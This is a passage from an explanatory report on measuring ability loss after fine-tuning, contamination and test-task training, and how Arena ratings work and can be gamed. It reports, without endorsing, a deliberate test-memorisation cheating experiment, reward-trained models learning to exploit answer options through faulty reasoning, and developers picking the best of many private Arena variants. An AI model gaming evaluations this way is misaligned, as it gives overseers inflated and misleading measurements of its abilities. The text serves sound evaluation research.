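A learning rate ten times higher therefore suppresses the model's writing ten times sooner and erodes its reading a hundred times sooner. The team saw a comparable gap between writing and reading in a model trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one. We can't assume the same step counts apply to a commercial chatbot, but the result gives some reason to expect that a short fine-tune at a low learning rate mostly hides abilities, while a long one or one at a high learning rate destroys them.

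The timing of the test also matters. When Palit and colleagues trained a model on new invented biographies, its recall of some old ones collapsed, partly recovered while it trained only on the new ones, and then slowly eroded. A developer who tested the model at the low point would have reported forgetting that further training partly reversed. Kotha and colleagues' explanation fits the early collapse well but doesn't cover the later erosion.

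### What 100 questions can establish

In *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning*, Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues (2026) report one of the larger drops for an ordinary fine-tune. They taught two small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3-4B, to plan jobs with a fixed set of industrial software tools without the tool descriptions in the prompt. They checked for side effects with 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag. Gemma's score fell from 84% to 69% when they trained a small set of added weights (LoRA of rank 8) and to 67% with a larger set (rank 32). Qwen's, trained only at rank 32, fell from 75% to 46%.

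A hundred questions are enough to detect drops of this size. The larger Gemma version lost 21 correct answers and gained 4, for a net loss of 17 points, give or take 9, and McNemar's test gives a p-value just under 0.001. Sampling error is an even less likely explanation for Qwen's loss.

The same questions are too few to support finer conclusions. Shemla and colleagues suggest that the smaller set of weights may be preferable where general reasoning matters, but its advantage in retention is a difference of only two questions. They also cite Qwen's fall from 75% to 25% in logic, but five MMLU subjects shared 40 questions, so this is probably a fall from six right answers to two. Most of their results come from single training runs, which makes them weak evidence about the method in general.

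It is less clear how much of the drop reflects lost understanding. The researchers ruled out some other explanations. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each full reply and judged the final answer, so unusual wording should not have lowered the scores much. Running the original Gemma at reduced numerical precision didn't lower its score either (87% against 84%). But the models had to reason step by step within 512 tokens, and longer replies were cut off, perhaps before reaching an answer. The training data also consisted entirely of facts about the tools and plans for using them, so a fine-tuned model might well have treated some exam questions as tasks to plan. Shemla and colleagues don't report how many replies were cut off or took the form of a plan. Reading the 21 lost answers would be a quick way to find out, and more useful than scoring another thousand questions the same way.

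### A loss that looks real

The best example of apparently genuine loss comes from compression rather than ordinary fine-tuning. In *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026) took Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, and limited each weight in its main layers to one of three values. They retrained it on 72.4 million tokens to limit the damage. Under letter scoring, the compressed model scored 23% on MMLU, slightly worse than guessing, and answered A to 98.6% of the questions.

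Malik and colleagues tested whether this was a format failure, in which the model knows the answers but is stuck on one letter. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the right answer from a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's hidden state (its internal representation of the text). They trained the probe on 8,000 other questions and tested it on all of MMLU. On the original model it reached 43.8%, close to the 44.7% that the model scored with its own answers. On the compressed model it reached 26.2%, barely above chance, even after further fine-tuning had made the model's choice of letters more varied. They concluded that most of the specialist knowledge had gone.

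This is probably right, but the probe could have missed something, because it used only the last layer and tested only for a letter. Its score closely matched the original model's own, which suggests that it mainly detected the letter the model was about to give. A model that still encoded the fact that vapour condenses but could no longer connect it with "B" would have failed in the same way. The measured loss also depends on the scoring method. When Malik and colleagues scored the text of the options instead, the original model got 27.0% and the compressed one 27.3%. No loss was visible because the original could hardly do the task in that form. They also acknowledge that longer retraining might have recovered more, so the result doesn't show how much knowledge three-valued weights can hold.

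### Telling the cases apart

It is much easier to prove that a model has kept an ability than that it has lost one. If any fair method recovers the right answers, they must still have been in the model, but a failed attempt may only mean that the method was wrong.

The easiest way to try to recover lost answers is to put a few solved examples in the prompt, which show the model both the task and the form of the answer. This recovered many of the pruned models' answers in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Examples about other facts can't teach the model the ones under test, so a recovered score is strong evidence that the model still knew them, provided that the parent model gets the same examples, since they may help it too. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses Gekhman and colleagues' more thorough version, in which the model answers each question many times,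 with different random sets of examples. A fact is classed as "highly known" if the answer is always right and "unknown" if it never is. A fact that went from "highly known" to "unknown" after fine-tuning would be much better evidence of loss than a single answer that changed from right to wrong.

Lenient scoring, by a person or a careful extractor, can show that a reply contains the right answer in the wrong form. In that case, the lost mark on that question doesn't indicate lost understanding. Lenient scoring can't help when a reply contains no answer, for example because the model ran out of tokens or wrote a plan instead.

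Probes work even when the model writes nothing useful, but success shows only that the information is present, not that the model can use it. A probe can also learn the task from its own training data. Malik and colleagues checked their probe on artificial hidden states, where it scored 100% when they had planted the answer and about chance when they hadn't. That makes their low score more credible, but the model could still store the knowledge in a form that a weighted sum can't read.

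The remaining method is to retrain the model briefly and test it again. What a recovery proves then depends on what the retraining could have taught. Zheng and colleagues could rule out relearning because they tested their model on questions that the retraining had left out. HyperRepair, a newer method, is much more practical and much harder to interpret. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, leave the fine-tuned weights alone and attach a small side network that corrects the model's final hidden state when a prompt looks general. A second network generates this attachment for each new model, based on how fine-tuning has shifted its hidden states on 150 general prompts. Across six models from two families, the repair brought general scores up to 93.4% of the parents' average and kept 99.5% of the performance on the specialist tasks. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B after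 training to classify contract clauses:

| Test | Parent | Fine-tuned | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 39.3 | 3.6 | 39.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 56.1 | 22.0 | 34.8 |
| MMLU | 71.8 | 55.0 | 62.9 |
| ARC, challenge set | 51.4 | 53.8 | 65.4 |

In the last row, fine-tuning had not lowered the ARC score, yet the repair raised it to 14 points above the parent's. The repair networks had been trained on questions from the training sets of most of the same benchmarks, including ARC, so some of the apparent recovery is new skill at those tests. But the side network is only about 0.13% of the model's size and could hardly have learned competition mathematics from scratch. Most of the ability behind the MATH score had probably survived fine-tuning, and the model may have been treating the problems as contract clauses to label.

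Relearning a task doesn't bring back lost facts, so any such recovery should be interpreted cautiously. After training on a sentiment task, the compressed model's score rose from 61.9% to 89.8%, which was 95.6% of what the original model achieved with the same training, even though the compressed model's specialist knowledge seemed to be gone.

Failed repairs are ambiguous too. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) tried a repair related to Palit and colleagues' successful one. It removed a shift shared by the changes to the output embeddings (the weights that turn a model's final state into probabilities for each token), and recovered at most 4.6% of what the model had lost in training on a new domain. Removing the whole shift mainly damaged what the model had newly learned. The paper's explanation is that the other weight changes had come to compensate for the shift, so removing it upset the balance.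 If so, the old abilities were partly intact, and the repair failed because it came after training instead of during it.

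## Why does training on benchmark-like questions raise the score?

The repaired contract-classifying model probably scored higher than its parent model on ARC because the repair networks had been trained on similar questions. Such training can raise a score without improving understanding. It may also happen by accident during fine-tuning, because many widely used fine-tuning datasets include material from the training sets of benchmarks. The resulting gain can hide a real loss of understanding when scores from before and after fine-tuning are compared.

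Suppose a benchmark includes the question about drops of water on a cold glass. If the training data contains the same question or a close copy, which is called contamination, the model may remember the answer without knowing why it is right. Contamination is often accidental, since developers collect much of their training text from the web, where benchmark questions circulate. Deliberately training on the test questions is cheating. But a developer can also train a model on thousands of other four-option science questions, none of which are in the benchmark. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task. They consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, when the organisers let all runners train in the mountains.

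Training on benchmark-like questions is hard to separate from ordinary pretraining. Some developers add instructions and answers to the pretraining data, or rewrite ordinary text as questions and answers. The Gemma and Llama 3 teams chose their mix of pretraining text partly by comparing benchmark scores, which can favour benchmark-like text even if nobody sets out to include it. Some researchers now allow for this when reporting results. *It's All Training* (2026) gives one average over 22 multiple-choice tests and another without MMLU, because its comparison models had been trained on MMLU's official training questions.

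### Memorising the test

Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, cheated on purpose to see how far it would get them. They used HELM-lite, a public set of ten tests from Stanford University, and old models with fewer than 250 million parameters. They trained each model on the test questions of nine tests and left out the tenth. The table compares one of these models, a BART with 139 million parameters, with the best model on the leaderboard in May 2025:

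| Test | Best on the leaderboard | BART |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 86.3% | 91.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.6% | 99.4% |
| OpenBookQA (science), left out of training | 97.2% | 0.0% |

OpenBookQA has four options per question, so guessing would have scored about 25%. A score of zero suggests that the model wasn't answering in the right form. It had trained on two other multiple-choice tests, MMLU and MedQA, and had apparently learned their answers without learning how to answer multiple-choice questions.

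This is an extreme case. Hasan and colleagues trained some of the models on the test questions 50 or 100 times, and did not try larger or instruction-tuned models. But it shows that pure memorisation produces very high scores on the memorised tests and almost nothing elsewhere. When a model has trained on the test task rather than on the test questions themselves, the gain carries over to questions it has never seen.

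### What practice teaches a model

Under letter scoring, a model answering the question about water drops has to rank condensing vapour above the other explanations, match it to the letter B, and give the letter instead of the words. This matching, known as symbol binding, is a separate skill. OLMo-1B, a small open model, still lacked it after pretraining on a trillion tokens.

Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin (2025), in *Fine-Tune on the Format First*, taught it this skill directly. They trained the model briefly on 32,000 multiple-choice examples, half from a science test called SciQ and half from SWAG, a test about everyday scenes. They then tried it on other tests, including CopyColors, an artificial one that needs little besides symbol binding:

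| Test | Guessing | Letter scoring, before | Cloze scoring, before | Letter scoring, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, easy set | 25.0 | 24.7 | 46.1 | 57.9 |
| HellaSwag | 25.0 | 24.6 | 39.8 | 51.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.0 | 20.9 | 33.9 | 49.0 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 50.0 | 51.6 | 73.4 | 62.4 |
| CopyColors, four options | 25.0 | 31.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 |

Before this training, the model scored close to chance when answering by letter, although its cloze scores show that it could often tell right answers from wrong ones. The 33-point rise on ARC therefore can't all come from learning new science.

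Some of the gain might come from learning content, though. A version that practised only on SciQ scored 58.3% on ARC, while one that practised only on SWAG scored 35.3%. Part of that difference comes from how well each version uses the answer letters, since the SWAG version got only 67% on CopyColors and the SciQ version got 100%. But it is very hard to teach only the format, and SciQ and ARC are both science tests, so practice on one may also help with the content of the other.

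Bunn and colleagues did this to help developers follow a model's progress during pretraining, when an ordinary letter score stays near chance until the model learns symbol binding. On ten saved versions of OLMo-1B, the usual ARC scores were flat or noisy, but the scores after format training rose steadily. Here practice made the test more informative because every version got the same amount.

Models also learn an answer style from practice. A model that has learned to reply with a single letter won't start with a preamble, so the scoring program can extract its answer. This style doesn't necessarily help with other kinds of question. For *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended ones. When they fine-tuned models on the multiple-choice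 versions alone, multiple-choice accuracy improved, but the share of questions that a model could answer in all four formats hardly changed. Training on all four formats raised that share from 12.1% to 19.6% in one model, GLM4-9B.

A model can also learn from this kind of practice to exploit the options, which often reveal the answer even without the question. Reinforcement learning encourages this because the reward usually depends only on the final letter. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) describes a model that had to pick an actress's date of birth from seven dates. It ruled out several dates in June and July as "too close to the New Year", then chose 5 July 1984, which happened to be right. Rewarding that answer reinforces the faulty reasoning that led to it.

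They then trained two Qwen models that can read images, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, by rewarding correct answers to about 5,000 multiple-choice questions. They tested both models with the options and, on questions that still made sense, without them:

| Model and test | With options, before | With options, after | Without options, before | Without options, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, MMMU | 46.6 | 50.9 | 11.8 | 11.6 |
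| 7B, MMMU | 51.6 | 56.4 | 21.4 | 17.1 |
| 3B, MMLU-Pro | 39.5 | 47.4 | 21.1 | 20.4 |
| 7B, MMLU-Pro | 53.4 | 53.6 | 27.6 | 27.0 |

Three of the four falls in the last column are too small to mean much, and the largest comes from only about 400 questions. A broader test by Liu, Li and colleagues gives better evidence. They built a program called ReVeL that rewrites multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones. Averaged over four benchmarks, the 7B model's score rose from 43.7% to 47.8% on the multiple-choice questions but fell from 28.5% to 24.7% on the rewritten ones, so a developer who looked only at the multiple-choice score would have thought the training had worked.

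It is less clear that the model understood less after training. It may have learned to answer with a letter even when the question had no lettered options, which would be a format loss.

Training on rewritten questions worked much better, with scores of 46.8% on multiple choice and 34.0% on open-ended questions. Part of the gain probably comes from familiarity with the test task again, because the same program rewrote both the training and test questions, and some of them required an unusual form of answer, such as a comma-separated list of trues and falses. Liu, Li and colleagues conclude that this kind of training promotes reasoning that transfers, which may also be true.

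### Why newer models looked better

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much of the difference between real models comes from training on benchmark-like questions. They tested 56 pretrained models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K, and compared models from before November 2023 with later ones. They chose this date because around then developers began to describe pretraining methods that could amount to training on the test task. Shifting the date by a few months made no difference.

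Newer models had often used more computing power, so the comparison had to allow for that. They fitted this equation:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

$A$ is a model's accuracy and $r$ is the accuracy of guessing. $C$ is pretraining compute, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Accuracy stays at $r$ until $\log C$ reaches $c_e$, then rises at the rate $\alpha$. $N$ is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so $\theta$ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. $\theta$ was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

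The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data for each test. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones much less. The newer models' lead shrank to 0.5 points on both tests, which was not statistically significant.

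This result alone leaves room for doubt, because heavy training might make any two groups of models look alike. So they tried to create the gap artificially. They took the larger of the older models and gave one copy of each the practice questions while leaving another copy untouched. If practice explains the newer models' lead, the practised copies should have a similar one, and they did:

| Comparison | MMLU | GSM8K |
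|---|---|---|
| Lead of newer models over older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same after identical practice for all | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lead of practised older models over unpractised copies | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same after further identical practice for both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Contamination could still explain some of the original gap, since newer models had more opportunity to see the test questions. The best evidence against this comes from ARC and HellaSwag, which evaluators usually run with cloze scoring. The newer models had no significant lead under cloze scoring, but when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues switched the same questions to letter scoring, as in MMLU, the newer models led by about as much as on MMLU. Memorising the questions should have helped them under cloze scoring too, because a model that has memorised an answer assigns a higher probability to its text.

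The gap between older and newer models on ARC and HellaSwag disappeared after all the models were trained on MMLU's multiple-choice training set. Memorisation can't easily explain this. A model might have memorised test questions along with their lettered options, which would raise its score only when it is scored by letter. But the extra training wouldn't have removed any answers the newer models had memorised, though it could have taught the older ones to handle lettered options.

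The reverse experiment gave a matching result. On MMLU, the newer models' lead vanished under cloze scoring, which suggests that they were ahead mainly because they were better at multiple choice rather than because they knew more. This is weaker evidence than the ARC result, since some models can hardly do MMLU in cloze form, as Malik and colleagues found with a small Qwen model.

The case for familiarity is also weaker for GSM8K, which has no answer options. A model trained on 600,000 mathematics problems may well get better at mathematics, so attributing the whole 19-point gap to familiarity seems too strong. For multiple-choice tests, though, several independent checks support the familiarity explanation, and similar results for 36 instruction-tuned and chat models suggest that it also applies to fine-tuned models.

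In the same data, every Pythia model scored about as well as guessing on MMLU before the practice, whatever its size. Afterwards, the larger ones did better, much as in other families. Comparing a fine-tuned model's score with its parent's can therefore miss damage. If fine-tuning had damaged a Pythia model, its MMLU score could not have revealed the damage, because the parent already scored near chance.

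### A loss behind a gain

A hypothetical example shows how practice can hide a loss of understanding. Suppose a test has 3,000 questions with four options each. The parent model understands 2,100 of them but matches its answer to the right letter on only 80% of those, or 1,680. It guesses on the other 1,320 questions and gets 330 right by luck, for a score of 67%.

Now a developer fine-tunes it on data that happens to include many multiple-choice questions. The model loses its understanding of 300 questions. It also gets better at using letters, and can now pick the right one for 1,720 of the 1,800 questions it still understands:

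| | Understood | Right by understanding | Right by luck | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 2,100 | 1,680 | 330 | 67% |
| With the loss alone | 1,800 | 1,440 | 390 | 61% |
| With the loss and the practice | 1,800 | 1,720 | 320 | 68% |

The loss of understanding lowers the score by 6 points and the practice raises it by 7, so the developer sees a gain of one point even though the model has lost a seventh of what it understood.

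Counting the answers that changed between right and wrong would at least raise suspicion. If the guesses are independent, 375 answers would change from right to wrong and 405 from wrong to right. But the count wouldn't show that the model gained by handling letters better and lost by understanding less. Cloze scoring might show this, since it doesn't use answer letters. The Llama-2-7b pair in Alzahrani and colleagues' leaderboard study looks like a mild real case, since chat training raised the letter score on ARC but slightly lowered the cloze score.

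The risk depends on the parent model. If it is a raw pretrained model that was trained on few lettered questions, fine-tuning can easily add several points. A current chatbot has probably been trained on so many that more would add little, which would make a loss of 6 points much easier to see. However, reward training on multiple-choice questions can still improve the chatbot's use of the options, as it did with the Qwen models.

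### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving every model the same training on the test task before comparing scores. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt tried this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026), using 24 benchmarks and 61 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned every model separately on each benchmark's training questions, then scored it on that benchmark's test questions.

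They wanted to know whether different benchmarks would then rank the models more alike. Their measure of agreement was Kendall's τ, which compares how two benchmarks order every possible pair of models:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Without the extra training, the average was 0.52, meaning two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of pairs. With it, the average rose to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The increase was especially large for NQ-Open, a test of factual questions with written answers. Its average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

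This is strong evidence that unequal practice distorts rankings. It is less clear that the new rankings are better, because benchmarks can give similar rankings and still miss something. After the training, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and that factor rose with the computing power used in pretraining. Perhaps most differences between models reflect one general ability once practice is equal. But the training might also remove real differences, such as one model's greater experience with medical questions. Nearly all of the benchmarks had fixed answer options, so the study gives little information about writing.

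There are practical difficulties too. Many newer benchmarks have no training questions, outsiders can't fine-tune some commercial models, and the training costs money. Scores can also depend on which training data is used. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) prepared the same model with different sets of mathematical reasoning data, and its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by over 16 points.

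Wang and Heckel's own method needs only one question with a known answer, which they use in a first round of reinforcement learning to teach the model the form of the task. In the second round, the model answers the benchmark's questions many times without access to the right answers, and training rewards whichever answer it gives most often. Results on MATH500 varied by less than a point across three different starting questions. The model practises on the test questions themselves, but when Wang and Heckel trained on half of them and tested on the other half, the scores were nearly the same.

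They applied this method to a pretrained mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and to several versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the published results, the fine-tuned versions led by an average of 27 points. After all the models received the same preparation, the lead nearly vanished. One exception, a version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill trained on a much stronger model's worked answers, stayed ahead.

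Wang and Heckel suggest that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with benchmark-like questions. That fits the other evidence, but the published scores came from different papers with different test conditions, which may have exaggerated the original gap. Reinforcement learning can also make a model more reliable at problems it could previously solve only some of the time, and a user might reasonably call that better reasoning. Wang and Heckel's study is the closest of these to a before-and-after check because it compares fine-tuned models with their parent model, though it tests for false gains rather than hidden losses.

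### Why developers keep practising

Developers have a reason to train on the test task even if they would all prefer not to. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a leaderboard as a game. Each developer has a model of a certain underlying quality and can spend effort $e$ on practice for the benchmark, at a cost of $c(e)$. The developer in rank $r$ receives a reward $R_r$, such as publicity or customers, and the reward for a higher rank is at least as large as for a lower one. The paper examines whether the game has a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer can do better by changing only their own effort.

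Suppose it does. In their theoretical model, extra effort always helps a better model reach a given score at least as much as it helps a worse one, so at equilibrium the models must be ranked in order of quality. The developer of the worst model is then last anyway and can save money by not practising. The developer of the next-worst model can then stop too without being overtaken, and so on up to the top. So the only possible equilibrium is that nobody practises.

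But if nobody practises, somebody may gain by starting. Let $e_r^{\text{req}}$ be the effort that would just lift the model in rank $r$ above the one ahead of it. Nobody has a reason to start only if, for every rank below the first,

$$c(e_r^{\text{req}}) \ge R_{r-1} - R_r$$

An equilibrium exists only if, everywhere on the leaderboard, overtaking the next model takes at least as much effort as the higher rank is worth. Otherwise, developers have an incentive to keep adjusting their training.

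If every model first gets the same practice on benchmark-like questions, it becomes harder for one to overtake another through extra training, because each further step adds less. Chen and colleagues estimated that, without shared practice, 18 extra training steps of eight examples each were enough to change the ranking of Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on the pronoun test WinoGrande. After 3,000 shared steps, it would take 384,668 extra steps. If a step cost one dollar and a higher rank were worth $1,000, the extra training would be worthwhile only in the first case.

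The larger number comes from extending fitted curves, so only its rough size matters. The theorem is also narrower than the abstract's claim that current benchmarks have no equilibrium, because that claim depends on how much a higher rank is worth, which is hard to measure. The claim seems likely enough to hold on a crowded leaderboard where a fraction of a point separates neighbours. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats tests as voters and models as candidates, and calculates how many tests a developer would need to train on to come first.

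A model may have been trained on benchmark-like questions even if its developer only wants to know whether fine-tuning has done any harm. The parent model and the fine-tuning data often come from people who are trying to raise benchmark scores.

### Could the remedy repair the damage?

Equal practice would reveal the hidden loss in the invented case. Suppose the parent and the fine-tuned model both train on lettered questions until they can give the right letter for everything they understand. The parent then scores 77.5% and the fine-tuned model 70%.

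This assumes that the practice doesn't bring back the lost understanding. If fine-tuning has only suppressed the model's understanding of those 300 questions, a little training on similar ones may restore it. Both models would then score 77.5%, and the developer would conclude that nothing was wrong, but users would get the version without the extra training, which still fails on those questions. This could happen, because brief retraining restored almost everything in Zheng and colleagues' experiment with invented biographies.

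On NQ-Open, training can remove almost all of the gap in rank between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. When Zhang and colleagues tested the models before this training, Qwen2.5-14B ranked second and its instruction-tuned version 24th. After identical training, they ranked third and fourth. The instruction-tuned model must have kept most of the relevant knowledge, or had little trouble relearning how to use it. But before the training, its answers to those questions would have been noticeably worse, at least by the test's standards.

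Zhang and colleagues describe their method as a measure of potential, meaning what a model can achieve after adaptation, and recommend testing a model directly to see whether it is ready for use. A check before release is about readiness, so giving both models the same practice can't replace the direct comparison, but it can help explain the result. A loss that appears only in the direct comparison is probably due to format or suppression. A loss that remains after the practice is more likely to be deep. If a loss appears only after the practice, familiarity with benchmark-like questions was hiding it.

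For this purpose, the practice should teach the format and as little else as possible. The usual training set for MMLU is a poor choice. Wang and Heckel point out that it consists largely of reading comprehension, so it would retrain one of the abilities the developer wants to check. Something like CopyColors would be safer, though none of these studies tried it as preparation for other tests.

Wang and Heckel's method gives the model no right answers beyond the first, but it can still conceal damage. Suppose the parent model answered a question correctly in 90% of attempts, and the fine-tuned model does so in 40%, with its other attempts spread evenly over three wrong answers. The right answer is still the most common, so the training rewards it and may raise its share to nearly 100%, which would hide a serious fall in reliability. If one wrong answer had become the most common, the training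 would reinforce that instead and make the loss look worse than it was.

*Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation* (Erkan, Boll and colleagues, 2026) describes a lighter way to teach a model a benchmark's format, without changing the model's weights. The method trains ten small vectors that go into the model along with the prompt, which takes about a minute and a half for a model with 7 billion parameters. Together the vectors contain only about 42,000 numbers, far too few to hold much new knowledge. They could still revive an ability that fine-tuning had suppressed, as a well-chosen prompt can, so a developer would also need to test the model without them.

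## What does an arena comparison measure, and can it be gamed?

Practice with lettered options gives a model little advantage in an arena, because the prompts there have no options and no required answer format. The best-known arena is Arena, a public website that researchers, mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena.

### From a prompt to a rating

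A visitor to Arena types a prompt, such as "Why do drops of water form on the outside of a cold glass?", and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor can keep talking to both, then votes for one model, a tie, or "both are bad". According to Arena's *FAQ*, the models' names appear only after the vote, and votes don't count if the visitor knew which models were answering.

Arena also discards some votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes filters that remove votes on prompts that try to make a model reveal its name (under 4% of votes) and on surplus copies of very common prompts (about 10%). Since September 2025, another filter has removed votes from people whose voting looks arbitrary.

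The remaining votes go into the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into ratings. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the ratings of two models, the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between them:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the platform's original paper, writes this with powers of $e$, which only changes the units. If A is rated 1,100 and B is rated 1,000, A should beat B 64% of the time. If a third model, C, is rated 900, B should also beat C 64% of the time, and A should beat C 76% of the time, even if A and C have never been compared. A program searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable.

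The program can also allow for voters' habits. People may prefer an answer because it is long or has a lot of headings and bold type, whatever its content. Arena's "style control" replaces the difference in ratings with

$$R_A - R_B + \beta\,(s_A - s_B)$$

where $s$ is a feature of the answer such as its length, and $\beta$ is estimated from the votes along with the ratings. If long answers win more often than the ratings alone would predict, $\beta$ absorbs the advantage.

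This correction can hide part of a real loss when the model under test is fine-tuned. Thede and colleagues' legally trained models, for example, wrote shorter answers that also left out needed content. Voters might mark them down for both, and style control could then remove part of the penalty for missing content along with the bias against short answers. It is safer to compute the result both with and without the correction.

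In May 2026, Arena corrected two more biases in the same way. In battles that it inserted into ordinary one-to-one chats, voters had favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to.

### What voters notice and what they miss

An arena can reveal damage that a four-option test can't, because voters read the whole answer. If fine-tuning makes a model write broken sentences, reply in the wrong language or ignore half of the request, most voters will choose the other model's answer.

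A confident error is harder to spot. A model might explain in fluent prose that the water on the outside of a cold glass seeps out through tiny pores. Someone who asked because they didn't know could easily prefer that answer to a correct but clumsier account of condensation.

Chiang and colleagues checked the voters' judgments in the platform's first year. They had graduate students judge a random sample of battles between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models again, without seeing the models' names. The students looked up the facts, which took three to five minutes per battle. They agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The researchers attributed the gap mostly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. The voters understated GPT-4-Turbo's lead over Llama-2-13b, preferring it in 81% of battles, while the two students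 preferred it in 87% and 89%. Errors in current models are probably subtler than Llama-2's, and voters may miss more of them.

The same paper looked at what people ask. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, and a clustering program sorted the prompts into 600 topics, the largest with only 1% of the total. Topic made a great difference to the result. With another model as judge, GPT-4 beat Llama-2-70b-chat on 97% of prompts about programming games in Python but only 53% of those about film recommendations. (These were small samples of 30 prompts.)

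An arena can therefore detect a loss only if visitors ask about what the model has lost. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) mentions a released set of 33,000 arena conversations with dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer, so a model that had forgotten Chaucer would not have lost any votes for it in those conversations.

Even a severe loss can have a small effect on the overall arena result. Suppose fine-tuning ruins a model's answers to one prompt in twenty and leaves the rest as good as before. The parent then wins all of the ruined prompts and half of the others, which is 52.5% of the votes. If the ruined prompts are all in French, a dozen votes on French prompts would expose a problem that barely shows in the overall result.

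### How many votes it takes

A developer who wants to detect a preference needs enough decisive votes, meaning votes that aren't ties. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real preference (80% power), the usual approximation is

$$n \approx \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84) \times 0.5}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

where $p$ is the true share of votes for the preferred model and 0.5 in the numerator is the standard deviation of a single vote between evenly matched models.

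| True preference | Difference in rating | Decisive votes, head to head | Total votes if each meets a third model instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 70 points | 196 | 784 |
| 55–45 | 35 points | 784 | 3,136 |
| 52–48 | 14 points | 4,900 | 19,600 |

The case with one ruined prompt in twenty would need about 3,100 head-to-head votes. The figures in the last column are four times larger because an indirect comparison estimates two results and subtracts one from the other, so each result needs twice as many votes. These figures are based on the assumption that the third model is about as good as the others.

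On a public arena, nearly all comparisons between a fine-tuned model and its parent are indirect. If 100 models were live and the site paired them at random, one battle in 4,950 would be between a given model and its parent. Collecting 784 such votes would take almost four million battles. Arena may also have retired the parent by then, since it can retire a model when a newer one in the same series arrives.

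A retired parent model keeps its old rating, but that rating comes from old prompts. Singh and colleagues found that Russian prompts rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A parent that was poor at Russian could have earned its rating when few prompts were in Russian, while its successor is rated on the newer mix. Singh and colleagues also simulated four models whose strengths differed between two kinds of task. Retiring one model halfway through a shift from one kind of task to the other changed the final ranking of all four.

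None of this applies to a private arena, which is easy to set up, though finding enough voters is hard. The developer sends the same prompts to both models, hides their names, randomly places the answers on the left or right, and collects votes.

### Choosing the best of many private versions

Singh and colleagues studied whether developers could gain an unfair advantage on the public site. They combined data from several sources, covering two million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They acknowledge that much of the team worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

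"The Leaderboard Illusion" mainly criticizes private testing. Arena let developers enter unreleased models under code names, see the scores and publish only the score they liked best. In the three months before Llama 4's release, Meta had 27 such versions on the main arena, Google had 10 and academic laboratories had none.

Picking the highest score from several versions of a model inflates the result even if the versions are identical, because each score depends partly on luck. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by secretly submitting the same small model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

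Arena correctly replied that the two scores had overlapping error margins, so the difference was only noise, but a developer exploits that noise by choosing the higher score. The main disagreement is about how much this raises a score. Singh and colleagues' simulations showed gains of 50 points or more, and Arena objected that the size of the gain depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, and said it shrinks to nothing as new votes come in.

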